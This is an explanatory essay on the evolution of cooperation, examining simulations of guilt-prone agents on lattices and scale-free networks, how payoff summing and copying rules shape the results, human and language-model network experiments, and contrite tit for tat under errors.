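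Once private guilt has replaced social guilt, a defector's partners cooperate with it nine times out of ten. In the example, a lone defector has about a 65% chance of taking over. Social guilt can then slowly invade the defectors if a mutant happens to find partners. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this cycle, from social guilt to private guilt to defection and back to social guilt. As in the decay through unconditional cooperators, defectors can invade because a harmless mutant has spread first.

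The older route, in which cooperators replace social-guilt agents, also remains open and is usually faster. A cooperator among social-guilt agents avoids both costs and gains an advantage of (γ + γs − c)/Ω per round, which is larger than private guilt's advantage of γs/Ω whenever γ exceeds c. At γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, the formulas give a lone cooperator a 5.8% chance of replacing social guilt and a lone private-guilt agent a 1.6% chance. A social-guilt mutant replaces defectors only about 2% of the time.

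These rates fit the long-run shares in a longer draft of the study, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, which used b = 2 and 100 agents. The shares at γ = 1.5 were:

| | γs = 0 | γs = 0.1 | γs = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt | 51% | 24% | 0% |
| Unconditional defection | 44% | 73% | 100% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 4% | 2% | 0% |
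| Private guilt | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The share of social guilt halves when the monitoring cost is one tenth of the cost of cooperating. At γs = 0.5 social guilt vanishes, although it still risk-dominates defection (1.5 + 5.5 is less than 9), because under the fixation formula a lone social-guilt agent has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of taking over a population of defectors.

Cooperation was higher at b = 4, but private guilt did not become established at any setting. It could displace social guilt, but defectors then took over the population.

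### The network experiments

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated structured populations on the 900-agent lattice and on scale-free networks of 1,000 agents. They built ten scale-free networks in advance so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single one.

Each agent started a run with one of the six strategies, chosen with equal probability. In each step, every agent played the ten-round game with each of its neighbours and added up the payoffs. It then picked one neighbour at random and copied that neighbour's strategy with the probability given by the Fermi rule, at β = 1. A run lasted a million steps, and the reported frequencies are averages over the last 100,000. The team ran each setting 30 times on the lattice and 200 times on the scale-free networks, with 20 runs on each of the ten.

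The runs start from a population in which all six strategies are common and measure which ones hold a share in the long run. They do not test whether a single guilty agent could spread on a network. The team's data archive (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*) lists a mutation rate among the simulation's variables, but the article describes only copying in the network runs. If agents only copy, a strategy that dies out early in a run cannot return.

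### What happened on the lattice

At b = 2, with a monitoring cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated the lattice for guilt costs between roughly 1 and 8. The comparable range in the 2017 well-mixed model was about 1.0 to 1.5. Unconditional cooperators sometimes emerged too. Private guilt, which never lasted in the well-mixed population, survived at some frequency for intermediate values of γ at monitoring costs of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

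At b = 4, by contrast, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of both costs, and social guilt dominated only when the guilt cost was high. A larger benefit mostly helped agents without guilt on the lattice, whereas it had helped social guilt in the well-mixed population.

### A patch of guilty agents among defectors

The payoffs show why neighbourhoods and b matter so much. Strategies are scattered at random at the start of a run. With the payoffs in the table above, an unconditional defector with four randomly chosen neighbours can expect about 2.5 points, compared with 0.1 for an agent with social guilt. Unconditional cooperators and private-guilt agents can expect to lose points. Defectors therefore spread first, and the outcome depends on whether any patches of other agents survive.

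Take a block of nine agents with the same strategy, three rows of three, with defectors on every side. The agent in the centre has four neighbours of its own kind. The agent in the middle of each side has three of its own kind and one defector, and each corner agent has two of each. A defector next to the block touches just one member of it, and its other three neighbours are defectors, from whom it earns nothing. With γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, the total scores are:

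| Strategy of the block | Centre | Middle of a side | Corner | Defector next to the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt, b = 2 | 2.96 | 2.12 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Private guilt, b = 2 | 3.00 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Unconditional cooperation, b = 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Social guilt, b = 4 | 10.16 | 7.52 | 4.88 | 0 |
| Private guilt, b = 4 | 10.20 | 6.60 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Unconditional cooperation, b = 4 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

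The centre agent keeps its strategy for now, because it can copy only its neighbours and they all share that strategy. Changes happen at the edge of the block. At b = 2, a defector facing the middle of a social-guilt side earns 0 points, while its guilty neighbour earns 2.12. If the defector compares itself with that neighbour, it copies the neighbour's strategy 89% of the time. The corner agents also earn more than the defectors beside them, so the block tends to grow. As it grows, more of its members have guilty agents on all four sides.

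A social-guilt block doesn't need nine members. Two adjacent social-guilt agents surrounded by defectors earn 0.44 each, because each gains more from the other than it loses by monitoring its other three neighbours. A random start on a lattice of 900 agents should contain about 50 such pairs. If the monitoring cost rises to 0.5, a pair loses points, but agents in a square of four still earn 0.40 each. At that monitoring cost, social-guilt agents in the well-mixed population had to make up 42% of all agents before they could out-earn defectors, whereas on the lattice a few adjacent ones are enough.

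Patches can survive even when social guilt does not meet the well-mixed condition at all. At γs = 1, the agent in the middle of a side still earns 0.95, compared with 0 for the defector, but the corner agents now lose 0.70 and are likely to defect soon.

At b = 2, private-guilt agents cannot hold the edge of a block against defectors. Those on the sides earn 1.20 while the defectors they face earn 1.80 by exploiting them, and those at the corners do even worse. But private guilt can survive inside a block of social-guilt agents. If the centre agent switches to private guilt, it avoids the monitoring cost with all four neighbours and earns 3.00 instead of 2.96, while its neighbours lose nothing. The gain from switching grows with the monitoring cost, to 0.20 points at γs = 0.5 and 0.40 at γs = 1, so private guilt gradually spreads outward until it reaches the edge, where defectors start to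 exploit it. This would explain why private guilt survives on the lattice when the monitoring cost is high but doesn't take over.

Unconditional cooperators can shelter in the same way, and they gain more by it when the guilt cost is well above c. The outcome then depends on b. At b = 2, a cooperator and a defector facing each other across a straight edge both earn 2.00, while corners clearly favour the defector. Defectors can therefore take ground from cooperators that have replaced a patch of social-guilt agents. Social-guilt agents that survive elsewhere can then win it back immediately, since they already form patches. In the well-mixed population this step was slow, because social guilt had disappeared and had to start again from a single mutant.

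At b = 4, cooperators on a straight edge earn 8.00 against the defector's 4.00, and those at corners earn the same as the defector. They can resist defectors without guilt, and they earn more than guilty agents wherever the two meet. This fits the finding that unconditional cooperators often dominate at b = 4. Network reciprocity protects them as guilt did at b = 2, without requiring them to punish themselves or monitor anyone.

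One lattice result doesn't fit this reasoning. At b = 4, social guilt dominated when the guilt cost γ was high, even though raising that cost only increases a cooperator's advantage over a social-guilt agent. Cimpeanu and colleagues don't explain this. Cooperators may sometimes die out in the first wave of defection, before patches form, though it's unclear why a high guilt cost would make that more likely.

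The team also measured clustering in selected runs by comparing the fraction of each agent's neighbours that used each strategy with that strategy's share of the whole population. Guilt-prone agents lived mostly among other guilt-prone agents and unconditional cooperators. The team chose these runs because they ended in a mixture of strategies, so the runs illustrate how coexistence works but cannot show how often it happens. In one pair of runs, with b = 4, γ = 1 and γs = 1, the guilt cost equalled the cost of cooperating. At that value, an unconditional cooperator and a private-guilt agent earn the same against every partner, which makes it easier than usual for the two to coexist.

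### Hubs and private guilt

On the scale-free networks, the results at b = 2 resembled those on the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at γs = 0.5. At b = 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice across a wide range of both costs. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the increase to private guilt, which became common at almost every combination of costs they tried.

Scale-free networks were already known to favour cooperation even without guilt, because cooperators can gather around hubs. Some of the plots therefore mark the level of cooperation reached without guilt, and only cooperation above that level can count as an effect of guilt.

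Suppose a hub has 30 neighbours, b is 4 and γ is 1.5. If the hub and all its neighbours have private guilt, the hub earns 30 × 2.55 = 76.5 points. A defector with only four links can earn at most 14.4, so if it compares itself with the hub, it will almost certainly copy the hub, which helps keep the hub's income high. If the hub defects instead, it earns more at first, 30 × 3.6 = 108 points. But its neighbours start to copy it, and it earns nothing from those that do. When all of them have switched, the hub earns nothing, and a neighbour that has kept a few guilty partners of its own can earn more than the hub.

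A private-guilt hub can also withstand many more defecting neighbours at b = 4 than at b = 2. It loses 1.05 points to each defecting neighbour at either benefit. From each guilty neighbour it gains 2.55 points at b = 4 but only 0.75 at b = 2. It therefore breaks even when 29% of its neighbours are guilty at b = 4, but needs 58% at b = 2. This may be why private guilt flourished only at the higher benefit. The calculation depends on hubs adding up their payoffs over all their links, one of the model's more debatable assumptions.

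Hubs explain how private guilt can withstand defectors, but not why unconditional cooperators fail to replace it. Whenever γ is above c, a cooperator earns (γ − c)/Ω more per round than a private-guilt agent against each of the six strategies. A cooperating hub gains this advantage on every link, so at γ = 1.5 a cooperating hub with 30 neighbours would be 1.5 points ahead of a private-guilt hub in the same position. A neighbour choosing between two such hubs would usually copy the cooperator. On these payoffs, cooperators should have gained most from the scale-free network, as they did from the lattice at b = 4.

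According to the article's discussion, private guilt, meaning self-punishment without regard to the partner's guilt, does not become a dominant trait, and guilt has to take account of whether partners can show it too, on a variety of networks. This is consistent with the simulations, because private guilt can be common without being dominant. But it leaves two different recommendations for anyone designing a group of agents. In a well-mixed group, or on a lattice at b = 2, some agents have to monitor their partners or defectors will take over. On a scale-free network at b = 4, the simulations suggest that many agents could skip the monitoring and still keep their guilt.

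## How far can the network results be trusted?

Networks can sustain cooperation even among agents without guilt, so the first question is how much the simulated results depend on guilt.

### How much of the cooperation is due to guilt?

The dashed line in the scale-free plots of Cimpeanu and colleagues marks the cooperation that network reciprocity achieves alone, but the article does not put a number on the gap between that line and the populations with guilt. The payoffs at least indicate how much private guilt could add. With b = 2 and γ = 1.5, a private-guilt agent that meets a defector loses 1.05 a round and the defector gains 1.80. Two private-guilt agents earn 0.75 each, which is 1.80 − 1.05. Between these two strategies, the repeated game is therefore a donation game with a benefit of 1.80 and a cost of 1.05. The ratio of benefit to cost is

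(Ω − 1)b / [(Ω − 1)c + γ]

which is below b/c whenever guilt costs anything. In the example it is 1.71 instead of 2, and at b = 4 it is 3.43 instead of 4. Against defectors, private guilt is just a more expensive kind of unconditional cooperation. Anything that protects it on a network must be network reciprocity or the presence of neighbours with social guilt, and private guilt by itself shouldn't lift cooperation above the dashed line.

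The lattice results are harder to interpret. At b = 4, unconditional cooperators won over a wide range of costs, which may mean that network reciprocity made guilt unnecessary. The scores along the straight edge of a block of cooperators support that reading, but actual edges are uneven, and defectors can outscore cooperators in other arrangements. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 8 points, while a cooperator with two neighbours of each kind earns 4. A lone defector inside a block of cooperators earns 16, and each cooperator beside it earns 8.

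A simpler model provides further evidence. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) simulated only unconditional cooperators and defectors, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2. When they divided each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, cooperators practically died out above T = 1.2, which they describe as similar to the outcome on regular networks. Rescaled so that R = 1, the donation game with b = 4 has T = 1.33 and S = −0.33, both worse for cooperators than T = 1.2 and S = 0. The comparison is rough because Szolnoki's team used a different copying rule.

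If unconditional cooperators cannot survive against defectors on a lattice at b = 4 by themselves, guilty agents probably eliminated the defectors first. Cooperators would then have replaced the guilty agents because they lose no payoff to guilt. If agents only copy one another, as the article describes, defectors can't come back after dying out. In that case, guilt would have made the cooperation possible but would not have persisted. A control run on the same lattice with only unconditional cooperators and defectors would show whether the cooperators can survive without guilty agents.

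### Why summed payoffs favour hubs

Because the guilt simulations add up payoffs, a hub can outscore other agents simply by playing more games. At b = 4 and γ = 1.5, averaging reverses the comparison between a guilty hub and a defector that exploits guilty neighbours:

| | Sum | Average per neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Private-guilt hub with 30 guilty neighbours | 76.5 | 2.55 |
| Defector with four guilty neighbours | 14.4 | 3.60 |

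When payoffs are averaged, a defector that compares itself with the hub copies it only about 26% of the time, instead of almost always. Averaging matters much less on the lattice, where every agent has four neighbours. There it divides all payoff differences by four, which has the same effect as lowering the intensity of selection.

Szolnoki and his co-authors measured what happens between the two extremes. They gave an agent with k neighbours and a summed payoff P the score

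αP + (1 − α)P/k

so that α = 1 means summing and α = 0 means averaging. With summing, cooperators dominated scale-free networks at every temptation tested. Cooperation fell steadily as α decreased, until the network had no advantage left. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, credits Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco with an earlier finding, in 2006, that averaging weakens the effect of scale-free networks.

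When payoffs are summed, cooperating hubs tend to displace defecting ones. In one run by Szolnoki and colleagues, the last defecting hub switched to cooperating after about 16,000 steps, and its followers soon did too. Cooperators still occupied most hubs when α was close to zero, but they lost those hubs to defectors much more often, so they could not use them to spread cooperation.

Summing payoffs across links helps hubs only if the typical game yields a net gain. Masuda charged each agent a participation cost h per link, on networks of 5,000 agents with eight links on average and a reward for mutual cooperation of R = 1. The charge made no difference on regular networks, where all agents had the same number of links. On scale-free networks, hubs led the spread of strategies only while h was below about 0.24. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks produced more cooperation than regular ones only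 for temptation payoffs up to 1.4, and at h = 1 they had lost this advantage.

This may explain why, in the guilt simulations, the scale-free network increased cooperation at b = 4 but not at b = 2. All six strategies start equally common, so the average initial value of a link is the average of all 36 entries in the payoff matrix. With γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, that average is −0.08 points a round at b = 2 and 0.80 at b = 4. A hub's extra links therefore give it no initial payoff advantage at b = 2. They do at b = 4, but a participation cost of 0.80 per link would cancel it.

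### Why the copying rule matters

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak, 2006) contains the best-known result about cooperation on networks. The result applies to large networks in which every agent has k neighbours and payoffs only weakly influence who spreads. Under the death-birth update rule, a random agent gives up its place and its neighbours compete to fill it. Selection then favours cooperation if b/c > k. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) describes this inequality as a condition for a single cooperator to have a chance of surviving among defectors.

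Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place next to both of them. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore receives an extra b, but it gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff is higher than the defector's if b > kc.

Under the Fermi rule, however, an agent compares itself directly with a neighbour. When a cooperator is compared with a defector, the defector has received b from that cooperator, which cancels the cooperator's extra payoff. The cooperator is left with a loss of kc, so under weak selection cooperation is never favoured, however large b is. The guilt simulations used this kind of rule with four neighbours and a b/c of at most 4, which would not satisfy even the death-birth condition.

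Neither result determines what happens in those simulations, because both assume weak selection, and selection is not weak at β = 1 with summed payoffs. Scale-free networks also have no single k. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree" for networks where every agent's links have the same total weight, but a scale-free network with equally weighted links doesn't meet that condition. The rules also don't cover agents that learn from their own rewards, because those agents don't copy others.

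The most credible network result is that social guilt does well on a lattice at b = 2, because social guilt depends less on the copying rule than private guilt does. A defector gains nothing from a social-guilt neighbour, so it has no income to cancel the advantage of clustering. In the earlier example at b = 2, even two adjacent social-guilt agents are ahead of every defector around them. Private guilt would fail the death-birth condition on a lattice even at b = 4, where its benefit-to-cost ratio is only 3.43.

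Even that finding concerns only the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift and both benefit if either one clears it. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Masuda expects a fraction 1 − r of a well-mixed population to cooperate, where r = 1/(2V − 1), V is the value of getting past the drift, and the total work is set at 1. At V = 1.5, half the drivers are expected to shovel.

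Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that placing players on a lattice often reduces the share who cooperate in the snowdrift game. Each player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so a player surrounded by cooperators gains by defecting. It is unknown whether guilt would help in this game, and it is not obvious that leaving the work to a willing partner should count as an offence.

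### Can a single guilty agent spread on a network?

*Cooperators Unite!* separates the problem of how cooperation spreads among defectors from the problem of how a cooperative population keeps cheats out. Any theory of cooperation must address both, and they are the first two tests of persistence. The guilt simulations did not test either one directly, because all six strategies were common from the start.

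The payoffs suggest that social guilt spreads from rarity much more easily on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. At b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, a lone social-guilt agent among defectors earns −0.40, because it monitors four neighbours that never show guilt, while the defectors earn 0. If agents update one at a time, there is about a 40% chance that a neighbour copies the guilty agent before that agent switches to defection. The resulting pair earns more than the defectors. Following the next few steps in the same way gives the first agent a little over a one-in-five chance of starting a lasting patch. In the well-mixed population of 100, its chance of taking over was about 2%.

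Unconditional cooperators, however, are harder to keep out on a lattice. In the well-mixed population, a cooperator's advantage over a social-guilt agent at these costs was only 0.06 points a round. On a lattice, cooperators also benefit from one another's cooperation in the first round, when guilty agents defect. Clustering helps cooperators against defectors for the same reason. Along a straight border between cooperators and social-guilt agents, a cooperator earns 3.80 points and a social-guilt agent earns 3.16.

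Tolerating one offence before self-punishment (G = 1) kept cooperators out of the well-mixed population, but it would probably be less effective on a lattice. At γ = 1.1 with free monitoring, a lone cooperator would earn 2.40 while its guilty neighbours earned 3.16, so it would struggle to spread. But an established cluster of cooperators would have the advantage along a straight border, where they would earn 3.60 and their guilty neighbours 3.16. Cimpeanu's team included only thresholds of zero and infinity, so they did not test G = 1.

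### How self-punishment differs from punishing others

Agents that give up some of their payoff to punish defectors are also vulnerable to cooperators who leave the punishing to others. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) found that placing agents on a lattice can solve this problem. The agents played a public goods game, in which each cooperator contributes 1 to a group's pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor r, and all members, including defectors, share the result equally.

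Their simulations began with equal numbers of defectors, punishing cooperators and non-punishing cooperators. Defectors spread first, leaving small islands of cooperators. Inside an island there was nobody to punish, so both kinds of cooperator earned the same, and random copying gradually sorted them into separate clusters. Each cluster then faced the defectors alone. At r = 3.8, punishers did better against defectors than non-punishers did once the fine passed a threshold, and the non-punishers died out. If punishing cost 0.1, a fine above about 0.33 eliminated the defectors too.

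This sorting does not reliably protect guilty agents. Punishers stop losing payoff when no defectors are nearby, but social-guilt agents lose γ in every new game they play with each other. Neighboring cooperators therefore have a constant advantage and can take over a guilty cluster before the cluster faces defectors on its own.

A fine lowers a defector's payoff and so helps everyone nearby, including cooperators who never punish, but self-punishment takes nothing from the defector. Agents with social guilt weaken defectors only by withholding cooperation from them, and agents with private guilt do not withhold it.

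Punishers do not always survive on a lattice either. In the simulations in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2012), punishers with a fixed fine could get caught in a cycle in which they replaced defectors, who replaced non-punishing cooperators, who replaced punishers. The cycle disappeared when cooperators raised their fines only after seeing a defector win over a neighbour, and lowered them again when defectors stopped spreading. Cooperators then punished only along their borders with defectors, and gave up very little payoff in total to do so.

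Guilt could in principle adapt in a similar way. Once defectors had gone, agents might stop opening with defection and so stop punishing themselves. But they would then behave exactly like unconditional cooperators until defectors returned, and would have to notice quickly when they did.

### What happens when people play on networks

All these models assume that agents copy neighbours who earn more. In an experiment published in 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the prediction that a heterogeneous network promotes cooperation. They put 625 people on a 25 by 25 lattice and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. For each neighbour, a person earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation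 fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation. Many people in such experiments are moody conditional cooperators, whose next choice depends on how many neighbours cooperated and whether they themselves did. In a model that included these people alongside steady cooperators and defectors, population structure neither helped nor hindered cooperation.

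Other experiments give similar results. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed how 400 people played on a lattice with either fixed or changing neighbours. They note that people in recent experiments cooperated much less than models predict. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tried five network shapes with 24 players each and found that the shape had no significant effect on average contributions. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) studied a coordination game and could match their simulations to people's behaviour only after replacing the assumed update rule with the one people actually used.

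Language-model agents have now played the Gracia-Lázaro game as well. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed them on the same two networks and told each agent what its neighbours had chosen and earned. The prompts called the two choices "GREEN" and "BROWN", so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The team also ran a version in which the neighbours changed every round. The average rates of cooperation were:

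| | Lattice, fixed neighbours | Heterogeneous, fixed neighbours | Lattice, changing neighbours | Heterogeneous, changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.368 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| Language-model agents | 0.291 | 0.314 | 0.238 | 0.361 |

With fixed neighbours, the shape of the network made little difference to how much people or language-model agents cooperated. People cooperated somewhat more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones, which suggests that keeping the same partners may matter more than the network's shape. The agents cooperated somewhat more with fixed neighbours only on the lattice.

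The similarity between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Ferraz de Arruda's team first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that they cooperated at very different rates. The team then used the Llama 4 model that came closest to the human data. Even this model reached its average differently, with agents that varied much less than people did (a standard deviation of 0.069 on the lattice, compared with 0.170). After agents defected on the lattice, their tendency to cooperate also changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

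The language-model agents also saw their neighbours' earnings divided by the number of links, so they couldn't see a hub's large total and had no reason to treat the hub as a more successful agent worth copying. Szolnoki and his co-authors found that scale-free networks lose their advantage in a similar case.

Neither experiment let players punish themselves, compensate a neighbour or see whether a neighbour regretted a choice, so the results leave open whether guilty players would survive on a network. They do count against the assumption that hubs spread cooperation because others copy successful neighbours. Private guilt on scale-free networks depends heavily on that assumption, while social guilt depends on it less because it also protects agents through the way they treat each partner. To test that protection, an experiment would have to let players visibly give up points after defecting,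 and compare how neighbours treat those who do with those who don't.

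## Does contrition help when harm is done by mistake?

The agents in the guilt models defect only when their strategy prescribes it, never by mistake. Real partners also do harm by accident. In those cases a guilt-like rule has an easier task, because it only has to stop one bad move from ruining a working partnership rather than reform a defector.

Accidents come in two kinds. In an error of action, an agent means to cooperate but defects, and knows that it has. In an error of perception, an agent is wrong about what it or its partner did.

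### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | D | C | D | C |

When one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the defection passes back and forth because each copies the other's last move. With the usual payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1), each player alternates between 2 and −1 and averages 0.5 a round, half of what it earned before the mistake. Another mistake may restore cooperation or may leave both players defecting. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) cites Molander's 1985 result that, at any error rate above zero, two tit-for-tat players earn the same in the long run as two players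 choosing at random.

The result is worse if errors can turn cooperation into defection but not the reverse. This is plausible, since an agent may lack the means to help but will rarely help by accident. Karl Sigmund shows in *The Calculus of Selfishness* that two tit-for-tat players then end up defecting in every round, and no later error restores cooperation.

### Standing and the contrite rule

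The economist Robert Sugden proposed a remedy in 1986, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. He called it T1, and later authors call it contrite tit for tat. Each player has a standing, good or bad, which both players know. Both start in good standing, and after every round the standings change as follows:

- A player that cooperated is in good standing.
- A player that defected is in good standing only if it was already in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. After any other defection it is in bad standing.

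A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not. After the same slip, the game now goes like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D (slip) | C | C |
| B | C | C | D | C |
| A's standing afterwards | good | bad | good | good |
| B's standing afterwards | good | good | good | good |

B retaliates in round 3 and keeps its good standing, because A was in the wrong. A tit-for-tat player in A's position would retaliate in round 4, but a contrite player does not, so cooperation resumes.

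Standing resembles a guilt level that can only be 0 or 1. Like social guilt, it excuses harm to a partner who is in the wrong. But a contrite player starts by cooperating, so it loses nothing until somebody makes a mistake.

A's loss comes from the game's own payoffs, with no separate deduction like γ. In round 3, A earns −1 instead of the 1 it would have earned from ordinary cooperation, so it loses b, or 2 points. B earns 2 instead of 1, so it gains c, or 1 point. Accepting retaliation is therefore partly self-punishment and partly repair, because half of A's loss goes to the victim, B, and the other half goes to no one.

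The repair is incomplete, because B lost 2 points from the slip. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*, which sets out Sugden's argument, adds that the game may end before B gets its turn. Sugden thought the amount of reparation was a matter of convention and considered variants, T2, T3 and so on, in which the offender must cooperate through more rounds of retaliation. Too little reparation would invite deliberate defection, while too much would lead an offender to give up on its good standing and keep defecting.

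If w is the probability of another round, an offender facing r rounds of retaliation does better by accepting them when

wʳb > c.

With b = 2, c = 1 and games that last ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), an offender would accept up to six rounds. This limit plays the same role as the upper limit on γ in the guilt models.

### How mistakes keep cooperators out

If players never make mistakes, unconditional cooperators could become common among contrite players by chance, as they can among ordinary tit-for-tat players. The economist Ken Binmore raised this objection to Sugden's claim that such rules are evolutionarily stable.

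When players make mistakes, contrite tit for tat and unconditional cooperation no longer earn the same. If a partner defects by mistake, a contrite player defects once without losing its standing and earns 2, while an unconditional cooperator earns 1 in that round. The cooperator therefore falls behind by c each time a partner slips, or about 0.01 points a round at an error rate of 1%. Under the fixation formula for 100 agents, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is then about 0.6% against contrite tit for tat, compared with 1.6% against social guilt at γ = 1.1. Rare errors thus protect contrite tit for tat only weakly, but at an error rate of 5% the cooperator's chance falls below 0.1%.

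Errors have the opposite effect on ordinary tit for tat, putting it at a disadvantage to unconditional cooperation. An unconditional cooperator that defects by mistake suffers one retaliation and keeps cooperating, while a tit-for-tat player that does so sets off repeated retaliation. Unconditional cooperators therefore do better, and defectors can then invade. Sigmund shows that this leads back into the cycle of defection, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation.

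Robert Boyd gave the general argument in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). Without errors, some situations never arise, and strategies that differ only in those situations always tie. If errors can happen at any time, every situation eventually arises. A strategy is then evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Boyd showed that a modified tit for tat meets this condition, but so does unconditional defection. Stability therefore doesn't explain how contrition would get started.

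Contrition can start fairly easily if games are long. Sugden calculated that with b = 2, c = 1 and an average of 50 rounds, reciprocators do better than defectors once they make up about 2% of the population. In the earlier setting of ten rounds and 100 agents, the fixation formula gives a lone contrite player about a 2.3% chance of replacing defectors, ignoring errors. That is above the 1% benchmark, but below the 7% for social guilt with free monitoring because a contrite player loses a point to every defector in the first round.

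### Contrition in tournaments and simulations

*The Complexity of Cooperation* describes a small demonstration at a US–Soviet conference in 1988. Axelrod had an American and a Soviet security specialist play nine rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which each choice had a one-in-six chance of being reversed. Players learned when their own choice had been reversed but not when the other's had. The American defected on purpose, correctly expecting the Soviet player to think it was an error, and won by 25 points to 15. With the same accidents, two contrite tit-for-tat players would have scored 27 and 22, so even the American would have done better.

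For a systematic test, Wu and Axelrod went back to the 63 strategies that people had submitted to Axelrod's second computer tournament. Games lasted 151 moves on average, and each choice had a 1% chance of being reversed. They added four strategies:

- Contrite tit for tat scored higher than all but five of the 63.
- Generous tit for tat, which here forgave 10% of defections, beat all 63.
- Win-stay, lose-shift ranked below 55 of them. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after P or S.
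- A generous version of win-stay, lose-shift ranked below 48.

Contrition came second to generosity because it corrects only a player's own mistakes, while generosity can end a feud no matter who started it. If a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite one, the feud continues until another error ends it, and the tournament's strategies had no special way of handling errors.

The ranking changed when Wu and Axelrod started all 67 strategies with equal shares of the population and let each share grow or shrink with the strategy's score. Generous tit for tat did well early but then declined. Contrite tit for tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000, because most of the surviving strategies could correct their own mistakes. The simulation introduced no new strategies, so it doesn't show whether contrite tit for tat could resist ones that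 appeared later.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) confirmed in *The logic of contrition* that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when errors of action are rare, whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. They then simulated populations that began as unconditional defectors, and kept adding random mutant strategies that could respond to the last round's moves and standings. The error rate was 0.1%, and each simulation ran for at least a million steps. With T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, 79 of 100 runs ended in contrite tit for tat or close variants of it. With T lowered to 3.5, 71 did, while 20 ended in win-stay, lose-shift or its variants and nine got stuck alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

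Two assumptions about the games favour contrition. The games were infinitely long, so the payoff a contrite player loses at the start against a defector didn't count. Players using any strategy also knew both players' standings without error, with no equivalent of the monitoring cost.

Tournament rankings also depend heavily on the entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the original contest and then held a much larger one. According to the accompanying summary, *A new preprint* (2025), the best of the original entries came 16th in the larger contest, and almost all of the top 15 were trained with reinforcement learning. The summary still recommends generosity in noisy games.

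### What the alternatives cost

A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, but forgives some defections at random. If it forgives too often, defection becomes profitable. A deliberate defector saves c now and loses b in the next round unless its partner forgives it, so the highest probability of forgiveness that doesn't reward defection is 1 − c/b, or 50% when b = 2 and c = 1.

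Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after one round of mutual defection. If A defects by mistake, A earns T and repeats its defection, while B earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation.

The table shows how many points are lost to one slip, compared with unbroken cooperation, when both players use the same strategy and make no further errors.

| Strategy | Defections, including the slip | Lost by the player that slipped | Lost by its partner |
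|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | no end | 0.5 a round | 0.5 a round |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous, forgiving 50% | 2 on average | 0 | 2 |
| Generous, forgiving 10% | 10 on average | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0 | 3 |

After a mistake, contrition and the more forgiving generosity waste the same total payoff, but only contrition makes the offender bear half of the loss. If an offender loses nothing after a mistake, a player who defects deliberately loses nothing either. Sigmund shows that every strategy earns the same against a generous player that forgives with probability 1 − c/b. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if T + wP < R + wR, which in the donation game requires b to be more than twice c.

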